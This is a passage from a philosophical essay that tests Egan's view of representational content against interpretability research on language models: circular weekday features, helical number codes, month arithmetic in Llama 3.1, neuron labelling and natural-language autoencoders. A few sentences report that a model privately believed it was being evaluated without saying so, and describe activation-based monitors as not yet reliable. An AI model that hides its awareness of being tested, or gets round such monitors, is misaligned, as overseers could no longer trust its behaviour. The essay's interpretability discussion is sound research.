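Shagrir and other philosophers would instead use an independent account of content to decide which mappings count. On this approach, a part of the network implements B2 only if it already represents whether the second pair match. Only this restriction, of those considered here, would clearly make content part of the theory proper, because we couldn't identify the theory's vehicles without using content. If that content was about objects in the world, Egan's division would fail.

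It is hard to see where the prior facts would come from, though. Fixing what the inputs and outputs stand for isn't enough, because the theorem of Sutter and colleagues already holds the mapping fixed at both ends of the network. All the freedom that makes the mapping trivial is in the intermediate states, so the restriction needs facts about what those states represent. If those facts come from the states' causal roles, as Geiger and colleagues think they often do, the account is circular, because we need to know which parts have causal roles before we can use those roles to assign content. A defender would need a source of content for intermediate states that doesn't depend on first dividing the network into parts.

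Egan can use mathematical content here without giving up her division, but it doesn't rule out the mappings for random networks. An algorithm already specifies the mathematical value of each variable, and those mappings respected the specified values.

### Predicting new cases

The remaining restriction is that a mapping must keep working on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues fitted their mappings on one set of names and tested them on another. No mapping worked on the random language model, but on the trained model the non-linear mapping was still perfect and the linear one still did reasonably well. The mapping for the random model had passed when the test used familiar names in new sentences. The new inputs therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that shows whether a mapping has merely memorized its examples.

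*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides evidence that this standard is useful. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Internal variables with a causal role in the models' behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to causes. Geiger and colleagues favour such a restriction because they think explanations should help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances.

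Egan can accept it too, since researchers can predict an output without saying what any internal state represents. Content may still influence which tests they run. They need some description of the task to decide that new names, or prices in another currency, are further cases of it, and they usually describe it in everyday terms. Egan already allows such descriptions for the capacities that theories aim to explain. The description helps researchers choose the test, but whether the network passes doesn't depend on what they call its states.

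No combination of these restrictions is known to leave exactly one mapping. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence about a model's internals can only narrow the possibilities to a set that the available tests can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. They also warn that researchers may project human concepts onto whatever structure they find.

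Egan could respond by being a realist about what the surviving mappings have in common. The tests that researchers choose depend on their interests, but the results don't, and she already accepts a theory whose ecological component works this way. Mace and Roskies would have a stronger case if the surviving mappings grouped states differently and researchers chose among them only for convenience, because the vehicles would then depend on pragmatic choices as much as the labels do.

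## What semantic labels do in explanations of language models

Researchers who study language models label parts of them "Monday" or "the Titanic". We can test what such a label contributes by replacing it with a neutral name, such as "direction 17", and checking which predictions or explanations are lost. If Egan is right, these labels are a gloss, and replacing them in a finished theory should remove only the help they give readers.

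### Weekdays on a circle

Some language models arrange the days of the week much as the 113-hour adder arranges its numbers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in order around a circle in activation space, and the twelve months around another.

They found the circles with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They grouped similar directions into clusters and looked for clusters whose points form a shape that doesn't break down into simpler, independent parts. Their statistical tests use only the positions of the points. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the tests ranked the weekday circle 9th and the month circle 28th, so someone who knew no English could have put both on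 a shortlist.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday, or which month is four months from January. The models' scores were:

| Model | Weekday questions | Month questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

They then intervened on the two models that could do the task. If Monday is day 0, day α belongs at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), which puts Monday at (1, 0) and Friday at about (−0.90, −0.43). In a question about two days from Monday, they could move the state at the word "Monday" to Friday's point. They also set the rest of that state to its average over all the questions, to remove any other information about Monday. The model should then favour Sunday. In the early layers, these interventions shifted the answers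 almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a question about the target day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

If we replace "Monday" with "position 0 of 7" and give the output words neutral names too, we can still predict that moving the state from position 0 to position 4 will change the answer from the word for position 2 to the word for position 6. The researchers needed to know the order of the seven words to fit the circle, but not that the words name days.

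The label does suggest further experiments. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the first moved the state towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday. Anyone who knows what days are might have guessed this, but "position 0 of 7" gives no reason to expect anything between two positions. Once we have the result, we can state it neutrally as the finding that adding "very early" moves the state towards the previous position.

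We also learn little from the label about what the circle does. The label "weekdays" fits GPT-2's circle as well as it fits Mistral's, yet GPT-2's answers to the questions are about as accurate as guesses.

One prediction seems to need the label, though later research on a closely related model points to a different explanation, which depends on how language models add ordinary numbers. Llama and Mistral do no better than guessing on plain modular sums such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. Someone who knew only that these models add modulo 7 would expect them to get such sums right, so it looks as if we have to say that they add *days*.

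### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models that can add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models also place numbers on dials, but with periods that suit the decimal system, namely 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the dial with period 10, the hand makes a full turn every ten numbers, so its position gives the last digit. The dial with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The models also use one direction along which the numbers increase. Combining a circle with this straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

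The formula for a number a therefore has nine terms, which are a itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock method. For 37 + 27, the period-10 dial starts at 7, turns by another 7 and ends at 4, while the period-100 dial ends at 64. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

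To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its state for the first number with the state that the helix formula predicts for another number. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the whole state from a run on that sum. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect. The helix did worse on some other tasks. For dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0, a general statistical summary of the same size captured more of what the model used. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may represent numbers with additional structure that the helix doesn't capture.

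The neutral-name test is not very informative here, because in pure arithmetic a state's cognitive content would be the same number as its mathematical content. The test is more informative when a model uses these dials to answer questions about the calendar.

### August plus six is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. They found that it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. Like the earlier models, it has a circle for the months, but it doesn't find the answer by turning the circle six places.

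They used distributed alignment search, the method of learned rotations, to find where the model combines its inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap in a different month or number of months and get the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests the MLP had begun to combine the month with the number of months. Their probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

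The best evidence comes from moving states between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the state from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, more than 60 per cent of transfers in this direction gave the predicted number, counting answers too large by exactly 100.

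This last experiment also shows that the model isn't adding modulo 12 at this stage. If it were, the sums 3 and 15, which both lead to March, would have the same state. But when the researchers copied the two states into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave different numbers.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 can't do plain modular sums either. If the model adds ordinary numbers and then converts the result into a month, it needs no general ability to add modulo 12, which might explain the failure. The label "days" seemed necessary for predicting it only because "adds modulo 7" was the wrong description. Part of the explanation is still specific to months, since the model must have some way of getting from 14 to February that it doesn't apply to plain modular sums. Feucht and colleagues leave that step for later work.

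Their result is compatible with the finding that models use the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word that names the day, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle. The circle can record which day or month the question mentions even if the adding happens elsewhere. The two teams also studied different models, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work like Llama 3.1.

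The experiments also make one interpretation function less arbitrary. If we looked only at the circle of twelve months, we could call any month 0, just as we can renumber the tokens of the 113-hour adder. But in Llama 3.1, August contributes 8 to the sum, because the transferred state makes the model print "14" and not "13". The months therefore get their numbers from their causal links to the model's numerals, although we could still reinterpret the numerals themselves.

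### One adder, several subjects

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18's MLP. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. With one exception, which the researchers set aside, the neurons that met their threshold for hours, months and weekdays were all among these 28.

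The table shows how one addition serves three kinds of question:

| Question | Inputs | Sum at layer 18 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 6 + 8? | 6 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| What month is six months after August? | August and six | 14 | February |
| What time is it six hours after 08:00? | 08:00 and six | 14 | 14:00 |

This supports Egan's claim that a device's mathematical description can be domain-general. To argue for it, she imagined swapping the visex and the audex, identical parts of a visual and an auditory system. Feucht and colleagues actually moved states between tasks, and the model often continued as if the states had been produced in the new task. A theory that described one device for adding months and another for adding hours would not explain why these transfers work.

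The Llama 3.1 case supports Egan's view of cognitive content less strongly. In the imagined swap, the same states go from representing something seen to representing something heard. But in Llama 3.1, a realist can say that the state at layer 18 has the same content in all three cases, the number 14, and that only the inputs and answers represent months or hours.

Egan could reply that a theorist may also describe the state as standing for a time in one question and a month in another, and that the choice between these descriptions makes no difference to what the neurons do. Replacing either description with "14" loses nothing at layer 18, but the new description still includes the number 14, which both Egan and the realist accept. Reuse therefore shows that the theory of the adding step doesn't need months and hours, and a realist who assigns numbers to that step does not deny this.

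The 28 neurons also behave differently across tasks. For hours, months and weekdays, about 17 of them read the two inputs through separate sets of weights, but for ordinary sums none does. The description "adds two numbers" covers all the tasks because it leaves out this difference.

### One algorithm or many rules?

Researchers disagree about whether language models have an algorithm for addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model relies on a collection of heuristics, simple rules that individual neurons carry out. They assign one neuron in layer 30 to two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the digits 005. The numbers this neuron promotes most strongly include "5", "05" and "005". On this account, the model answers correctly when enough rules promote the same number.

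A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues in 2025. One of the model's features works like an entry in an addition table. It becomes active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues also found addition features active in text that isn't about sums, which is further evidence that models reuse arithmetic.

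The two accounts are more similar than they appear. Feucht and colleagues describe a pair of neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even. Together the neurons form the period-2 dial, although each looks like a heuristic on its own. Switching them off makes the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as January or March instead of February. A feature for 6 and 9 could likewise be one small part of a period-10 dial.

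The difference matters when we want to predict the result of an intervention. If the neurons form dials, setting all the dials to a new sum should produce the matching answer. For "four months after March", setting them to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Feucht and colleagues got the predicted pattern, but only by making the change ten times as strong as the natural signal. They suggest that the dials alone may not fully control the later layers, so other rules may also be involved.

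In either case, the dispute belongs to what Egan calls the theory proper, because "ends in 5", "even" and "between 4 and 6" are all mathematical descriptions. It can be settled without deciding whether the model represents months.

### How a neuron gets its label

Researchers have no comparable description for most parts of a language model. They usually label a part by looking at the text that activates it, and since 2023 they have used other language models to automate this. In the method OpenAI introduced that year, one model takes passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short label. A model given only the label then predicts how active the neuron will be on other text. The label's score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activity.

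Suppose that a neuron's activity is 9 on a passage about the Titanic, 6 on one about another steamship, and 0 on a recipe, a football report and a tax form. A model given the label "the Titanic" might predict 10 for the first passage and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the predictions and the neuron's actual activity is about 0.79. If the label were "the Titanic and other steamships", the model might predict 10 and 6 for the first two passages and 0 for the rest, which raises the correlation above 0.99.

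In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggesting that about 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

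The two figures come from different models, tools and measures, and Cammarata stresses that the new one depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, says Goodfire also reports that automatic explanations predict when neurons fire, and that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. If a model depends mainly on strong activations, labels that describe only those may miss less than they seem to.

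Here the neutral name "neuron 17" doesn't help us predict which text will activate the neuron, while the label "the Titanic" lets us predict it fairly well. But the label combines the claim that the neuron is active on text about the Titanic with the claim that it represents the Titanic, and the score tests only the first. If we call it "neuron 17, which is active on text about the Titanic", we can make all the same predictions without the claim about representation. Egan can accept the correlation as part of the theory.

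Cammarata's example also shows how much a label can leave out. When the Titanic neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The labelling tool used only the text before each activation, so its label left this out. One researcher might therefore label the neuron by what precedes its activity and another by the word that comes next, just as one biologist says a frog's cells represent a fly and another says they represent food.

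### Text that already means something

Egan's correlations are harder to state for language models than for Marr's filter. The filter's output correlates with boundaries between surfaces, which exist whether or not anyone understands them. Cammarata describes a language model neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", later in training to "diy", and then also to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters. Because "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning, the neuron's correlation is easiest to state in terms of what its inputs mean to people who read English.

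Cammarata doesn't raise this as a problem for Egan, but it makes her division between the theory proper and the gloss somewhat harder to maintain. She wants the theory proper to be fully naturalistic, but its ecological component would now mention the meanings of words. She could say that these meanings belong to readers and writers, not to the neuron. That would keep the neuron's own content in the gloss, just as a theory of how people catch flies can mention flies without saying that any brain state represents them. But to make the theory naturalistic, she would still need to replace the meanings with a very long list of word sequences, or wait for someone to explain in naturalistic terms what words mean to people.

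The inputs have meanings, but this doesn't establish the realist's view that the neuron's activity has one too. For example, a library's sorting machine can send books about ships to one shelf by reading their catalogue numbers. We can describe the result by subject without supposing that any part of the machine represents ships.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label can also look convincing when it corresponds to nothing the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed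 to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. One such test for a label would be to run the same labelling procedure on a random network and compare the scores. A random network still responds differently to different text, so a label might predict some of its activity correctly. The Titanic label would then describe a real correlation in a part that does nothing for the model. To rule this out, researchers need to intervene on the part, as they did with the adders.

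### Translating a whole state into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a more demanding method to score descriptions. The method starts with two copies of the language model being studied. The first learns to turn one of the model's activations into text, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

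A neutral name such as "activation 17" would fail this test, because nobody could rebuild a particular list of numbers from it. The descriptions also became more informative during training in all three Claude models that the researchers tested. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped show that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so.

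But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which the word "violin" makes the second copy produce a pattern that has nothing to do with music. The reconstruction would still be accurate, but a person who read the description as ordinary English would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful, so they checked their case studies in other ways, such as changing the prompt and using other interpretability methods.

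The reconstruction score measures how much of the activation can be recovered from the words, and the separate checks support reading those words as English. These checks again concern correlations and effects. For example, if a description mentions an evaluation, researchers can remove the signs of an evaluation from the prompt and see whether the description changes.

### Gloss or placeholder?

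On Egan's account, a gloss accompanies a theory. Nobody has a function-theoretic description of the Titanic neuron, so for now its label is closer to a placeholder for unfinished theory, like "shape from shading", than to a gloss.

The month circle shows how a theory can replace a placeholder. Engels and colleagues established that models use such circles, but not how the models get from a starting month to an answer. The circular shape and the label suggested addition modulo 12. Feucht and colleagues then found that Llama 3.1 uses ordinary addition instead, which they could describe without mentioning months. "Month" is now a gloss on the addition step, but it is still a placeholder in the account of how the model converts 14 into February.

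It is less clear what would replace "the Titanic". In one sense researchers already have the mathematics, because they can write down exactly how the neuron's activity depends on its inputs and weights. But this formula has none of the advantages Egan sees in a familiar function such as vector subtraction. She allows for such cases, including Marcus's model of grammar.

The label might be permanent, because no simpler description exists, and in that case it would no longer be a placeholder. A realist could argue that if a theory can't do without a label, the label must be part of the theory. Egan could answer that the theory needs only the neuron's correlation with certain texts and its effect on the next word. On this view, the label would abbreviate these facts, and "represents the Titanic" would add nothing to them. Egan's answer is better for the Titanic neuron, because every test of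 its label so far has tested when the neuron fires or what it promotes.

However, in Egan's best examples, a familiar mathematical function makes sense of what would otherwise look like a mixed collection of inputs and outputs. For the neuron that responds to "diy" and "do it yourself", we rely on the everyday description instead. With this answer, Egan can still keep content out of the theory, but she can't say that mathematics makes this neuron intelligible.

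### Text before mechanism

Some researchers now put less effort into finding complete mechanisms. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team set out a new direction of this kind.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, although Lindsey doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

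Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two of the team's members, Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, had worked on the circuits and circular representations that make Egan's view look most promising.

These decisions show that useful labels can come before a theory and that researchers can act on them without one. This is compatible with Egan's view, which is about what belongs in a finished theory, not the order of discovery.

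The decisions also don't show that no theory is available. Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something it shouldn't have. A team could change its priorities for these reasons even if a complete account were possible but slow to produce. Cammarata is more hopeful about studying a network's neurons directly, but most of the progress in that essay is in finding out what neurons respond to. This gives researchers better labels but not yet a function for each neuron.

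The success of translation doesn't favour realism about content either. A monitor that reports "the model suspects a test" is useful if that report reliably accompanies certain behaviour, whether or not the underlying state represents a test. A program could halt the model whenever direction 17 became active, without any label. The people who decide whether the program should halt the model need the label, because they want to know about suspicion and deception, and they can't learn about either from the name "direction 17".

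## Does content explain success and error?

Realists about content think that an animal or a machine succeeds at a task because its internal states represent the world correctly, and fails because they misrepresent it. For example, two drivers may use their road maps in the same way, but the one with an accurate map crosses the river, while the one whose map shows a nonexistent bridge has to stop at the water. Realists think cognitive science needs explanations of this kind. If they are right, cognitive content belongs in the theory proper. This argument is better than one that starts from the usefulness of labels, because success depends on the world as well as on the mechanism.

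### Matthen's sphere

Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, begins with a single cell in the retina. The cell responds to light in a small patch of the image. It fires faster when the centre of the patch is bright or the area around the centre is dark, and more slowly in the opposite conditions. As a simplified illustration, let the patch be a row of three points, with 1 for light and 0 for dark, and let the response be the middle value minus the average of the outer two:

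| Light at the three points | Change from the resting rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | +0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The cell fires faster when an edge lies just left of the centre and more slowly when it lies just right. Matthen agrees with Egan that this mathematical description doesn't settle what the cell detects in the world.

Matthen disagrees with Egan about mistakes. Clever lighting can make a non-spherical object look like a sphere, and the visual system then goes through the same steps as it does with a real sphere. The steps alone don't show that one case is an error, so Matthen looks at what people do next. Let a C-object be anything that puts the visual system in the same state as a sphere does. People cup their hands to pick up a C-object, and they expect it to roll if it is on a slope. But they have learned that spheres roll, not that C-objects do.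 Matthen concludes that they expect the C-object to roll because they take it to be a sphere. If children in very different surroundings all come to respond this way, even with little experience of spheres, the link between C-objects and spheres is probably innate. The content *sphere* would then come from the visual system itself.

Egan can explain why cupping the hands usually works by noting that C-objects are usually spheres. Matthen thinks content also explains why people cup their hands.

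In *Explaining Representation*, her 2014 reply to Matthen's criticisms, Egan agrees that facts about the environment belong in the explanation, but not in the description of the mechanism. Theorists must consider an animal's surroundings to work out what its visual system computes, but she regards this as a point about method. She adds that a computational theory doesn't have to explain why a creature has its mechanism. Biologists can explain why some animals have compound eyes without mentioning representation.

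Egan suspects Matthen's deeper reason is that conscious experience presents the world as a certain way, so the unconscious states behind it must do so too. She replies that a theory of the mind should explain this feature of experience rather than assume it. She says that anyone who thinks content helps identify a mechanism needs to look closely at actual models and at what those models imply about changed circumstances.

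Egan's view can explain the cupped hands, although her reply doesn't discuss the sphere. The state that C-objects produce triggers the movement, whether or not a sphere is there. The expectation that the object will roll is harder to explain, because an expectation is itself about something. Egan can describe how earlier experience linked the visual state to the expectation, but she must also explain what makes it an expectation about rolling, and her account of beliefs is less secure than her account of vision.

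### Shea on what counts as success

Shea has developed the argument from success into a full theory of content. It depends on what he calls task functions, which are the outcomes that count as successes for a system. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, sets out his two conditions for an outcome to be a task function:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
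2. Evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has stabilized it, or someone designed the system to produce it.

A frog catching food meets both conditions. An internal state then represents a condition in the world if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" part in explaining how the system performs its task functions. Calling an act successful in this sense doesn't praise it. Shea points out that someone who catches a falling child and someone who stabs a victim in the heart may both succeed because they represent the world correctly.

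Egan objects to the word "unmediated". Shea holds that the frog's state represents nutritious flying objects, because an explanation that mentions small dark things instead would be opaque unless it added that such things are usually nutritious. Egan replies that the state's correlations with nutritious objects and with small dark things are both objective, and that the frog exploits both. The correlation with nutritious objects seems more direct only because we began by asking how the frog gets nutrients. If Shea chooses it because it makes the explanation easier to follow, he is making the kind of pragmatic choice that she says determines content.

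In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a set of replies with the same title as his book, Shea answers that causes determine content, however easy or hard the explanation is to follow. He gives the example of a rat that finds food in a maze. A cell in its brain was firing when it set off, and that firing correlates with the rat's location, a black dot on the floor there, and the arrangement of visible landmarks. The rat reached the food because of where it started, and the dot made no difference, so the cell represents the location. Similarly, an object's mass tips the scales, even if its volume correlates with its mass. A fly's being black doesn't help a frog survive, but Shea admits that it may be unclear whether *fly* or *nutritious flying object* names the cause.

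This is a good answer to the charge that Shea relies on what theorists find transparent. But the fly's colour did contribute to the meal, because the frog wouldn't have snapped at something it couldn't see. To exclude the colour, Shea has to take the snap as given and ask what made it succeed. Neander asks what makes a toad's cells fire, and her answer is something worm-like. Both questions have objective answers, but theorists have to decide which one determines content. Egan can say that this decision depends on what they want to explain. Shea can reply that content is supposed to explain success, and only his question is about success.

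### Heemskerk's face cells

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's condition that content belongs in the theory proper only if scientists use it to sort internal states and a naturalistic relation determines it. Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both requirements.

Chang and Tsao studied brain cells that respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell in effect multiplies these numbers by its own 50 weights and adds up the results, which is called a dot product. Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both types compute the same function, so Chang and Tsao must be using content to tell the two types apart.

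But two cells that perform the same operation with different weights compute different functions. Suppose two numbers describe each face, one for its width and one for its skin tone. A cell with weights (1, 0) responds to the face (3, 5) with 3, while a cell with weights (0, 1) responds with 5. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and argues that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which depend on what each cell responds to in the world. Egan doesn't need such a principle. The weights describe how the cell responds to its inputs, and the fact that the first input varies with the width of a face can be part of the ecological component.

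Heemskerk also argues that changing the content would change the system. If faces became flat but gave off distinctive sounds, and the cells came to respond to those sounds, the monkeys would either stop recognizing faces or recognize them by a different strategy. But this example changes the signals the cells process. Egan's Visua and Twin Visua receive the same signals, one from edges and the other from shadows, so nothing inside them has to change.

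To meet the condition about naturalistic relations, Heemskerk appeals to what the system itself can encode and decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50. A researcher could use the first neuron to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not. On Heemskerk's account, the neuron therefore does not represent the difference between the colours. The brain's wiring sets this limit, regardless of what the researchers are interested in.

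Such limits exclude many contents, but they can't distinguish between two things that produce the same signals. Chang and Tsao, for example, used computer-generated pictures. If these produce the same signals as real faces, the limits don't determine whether the cells represent the shapes of faces or the shapes in pictures. Heemskerk thinks a little indeterminacy is harmless if the explanation still works, and points out that several mathematical functions can describe the same neural structure. This comparison is awkward for Egan, who keeps mathematical content in the theory even though it is indeterminate in a similar way.

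Heemskerk doesn't defend every use of representational language, and offers three principles for finding studies in which content is explanatory:

1. The study should include a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode.
2. It should describe the content in precise technical terms.
3. The representations should serve a capacity that connects back to the external world, such as recognizing faces.

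Even "face" is a gloss in this example by the second principle, because Chang and Tsao define the measurements of shape precisely but don't precisely define a face. The first principle is easier to apply to artificial networks than to monkeys. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, but only hypothesized that the brain decodes the cells in the same way. Researchers have tested which activity the later layers of the 113-hour adder use by removing the rest. But the adder fails the third principle unless someone uses it for something like a rota, so Heemskerk's principles give no reason to include hours in its theory.

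### Correlations in place of representation

Egan's general answer to these critics is that causes and correlations already explain success. In *Content is pragmatic*, she agrees with Shea that an explanation has to include things beyond the animal's body. A fly can cast many patterns of light on a frog's eye, and a list of those patterns would leave out what they have in common. The explanation therefore has to include the correlation between flies and the frog's internal state. Once it does, Egan argues, "the state represents a fly" is only a convenient shorthand.

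Shea considered this objection in his book and replied that "it concedes everything we need", leaving only a dispute about the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal.

We can test Egan's claim by rewriting an explanation without mentioning representation. A realist might say that the frog stayed hungry because its cells misrepresented a metal pellet as a fly. We could say instead that the cells fired because the pellet was small, dark and moving, that most such things in the frog's pond are edible flies, and that this one was metal. The second version gives at least as much information as the first.

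But it assumes that the snap was supposed to produce a meal. Shea objects that we can't tell from correlations which of a system's regular outcomes count as successes. A frog's snap may also make a small splash every time, but nobody counts that as a success. Shea identifies the successes from the history of the behaviour, in which catching food helped frogs survive and splashing didn't. Egan identifies them from the capacity the theorist set out to explain. She could also add the history to her theory, since it consists of causal facts. The theory would then contain all the facts Shea uses to define content.

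Whether she would then have removed content or only redescribed it depends on what those facts determine. When physicists explain a burn by the motion of molecules in a hot pan, they say what the pan's temperature consists in, and don't deny that it has one. Shea could likewise say that content consists in the facts about the frog. The comparison works if those facts determine one content, or at least a limited range, as the facts about the molecules determine one temperature.

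Egan thinks that natural relations don't determine content. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes from Egan's book, she says that the sciences explain how a subject's activity is "directed at relevant aspects of the world", but that this directedness "doesn't yield determinate content and correctness conditions", which come only with a gloss. The argument from success therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about whether natural relations determine content. If they do, Egan's ecological component already includes the basis of content, and she has no good reason to call content a gloss. If they don't, the explanation of success can still use the correlations, but theorists have to choose the content.

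### What makes a network's answer wrong?

Neither Egan nor Shea discusses the 113-hour adder, but both could say that its environment during training was the list of pairs with their answers, together with the program that computed the loss and adjusted the weights. After training, its environment would be whatever supplies the inputs and uses the outputs. Shea could say that giving the listed answer is a task function, because the network does it for many inputs and feedback stabilized it. Egan's ecological component would include the fact that the listed answers were sums modulo 113, which is why adding modulo 113 kept the loss low.

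A user can make the network's answers wrong without changing the network. Suppose the last of the 113 employees on the night-shift rota leaves. The network still answers 37 for 100 plus 50, but with 112 people the turn falls to position 38, so the wrong person comes to work even though the addition is correct. To explain the error, we need the length of the new list and the function the network computes. We can call the output a misrepresentation of whose turn it is, but this adds no further cause.

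Training can also make the standard of correctness unclear. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) put wrong answers into the training data of networks that learn modular addition. In one set of experiments, they trained on half of all pairs and gave 35 per cent of these random answers. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, a network memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all new pairs right. With enough weight decay, it gave the true sum even for pairs with a wrong answer in the training data. Its accuracy on the training data, scored against the answers given there, therefore fell to about 65 per cent, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed near 100 per cent.

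Suppose that the training data for a 113-hour adder gave 20 as the answer to 100 plus 50. The two kinds of network would differ as follows:

| Network | Answer | Judged by the training data | Judged by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes the wrong answers | 20 | right | wrong |
| Ignores the wrong answers | 37 | wrong | right |

It is hard to say which answer Shea's account should count as a success. In the first network, feedback stabilized both a general ability to add and the particular answer 20. The training history explains how the network came to have both, but doesn't determine which one is the standard. Egan can say that a researcher studying addition will call 20 a mistake, while one studying memory will call it correct. This supports her view that judgements of error can depend on what the researcher is trying to explain. But the example is unusual, because Doshi and colleagues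 set up two standards on purpose, and a frog's evolutionary history may not contain a similar conflict.

### Errors and exceptions

What counts as an error inside a network depends on a further choice. Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the property. They imagine a network that almost perfectly implements the three-variable algorithm for Premack's task. For one pair of different objects, such as a moon and a square, the network enters the state it normally enters when a pair matches, and gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that this state misrepresents the pair as matching.

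But we could write a second algorithm that treats a moon and a square as an exception. It would fit the network perfectly, so the internal state would be exactly what the algorithm requires. The state counts as an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. The larger system might tend to correct the response as a mistake, or simpler algorithms might generally make better predictions.

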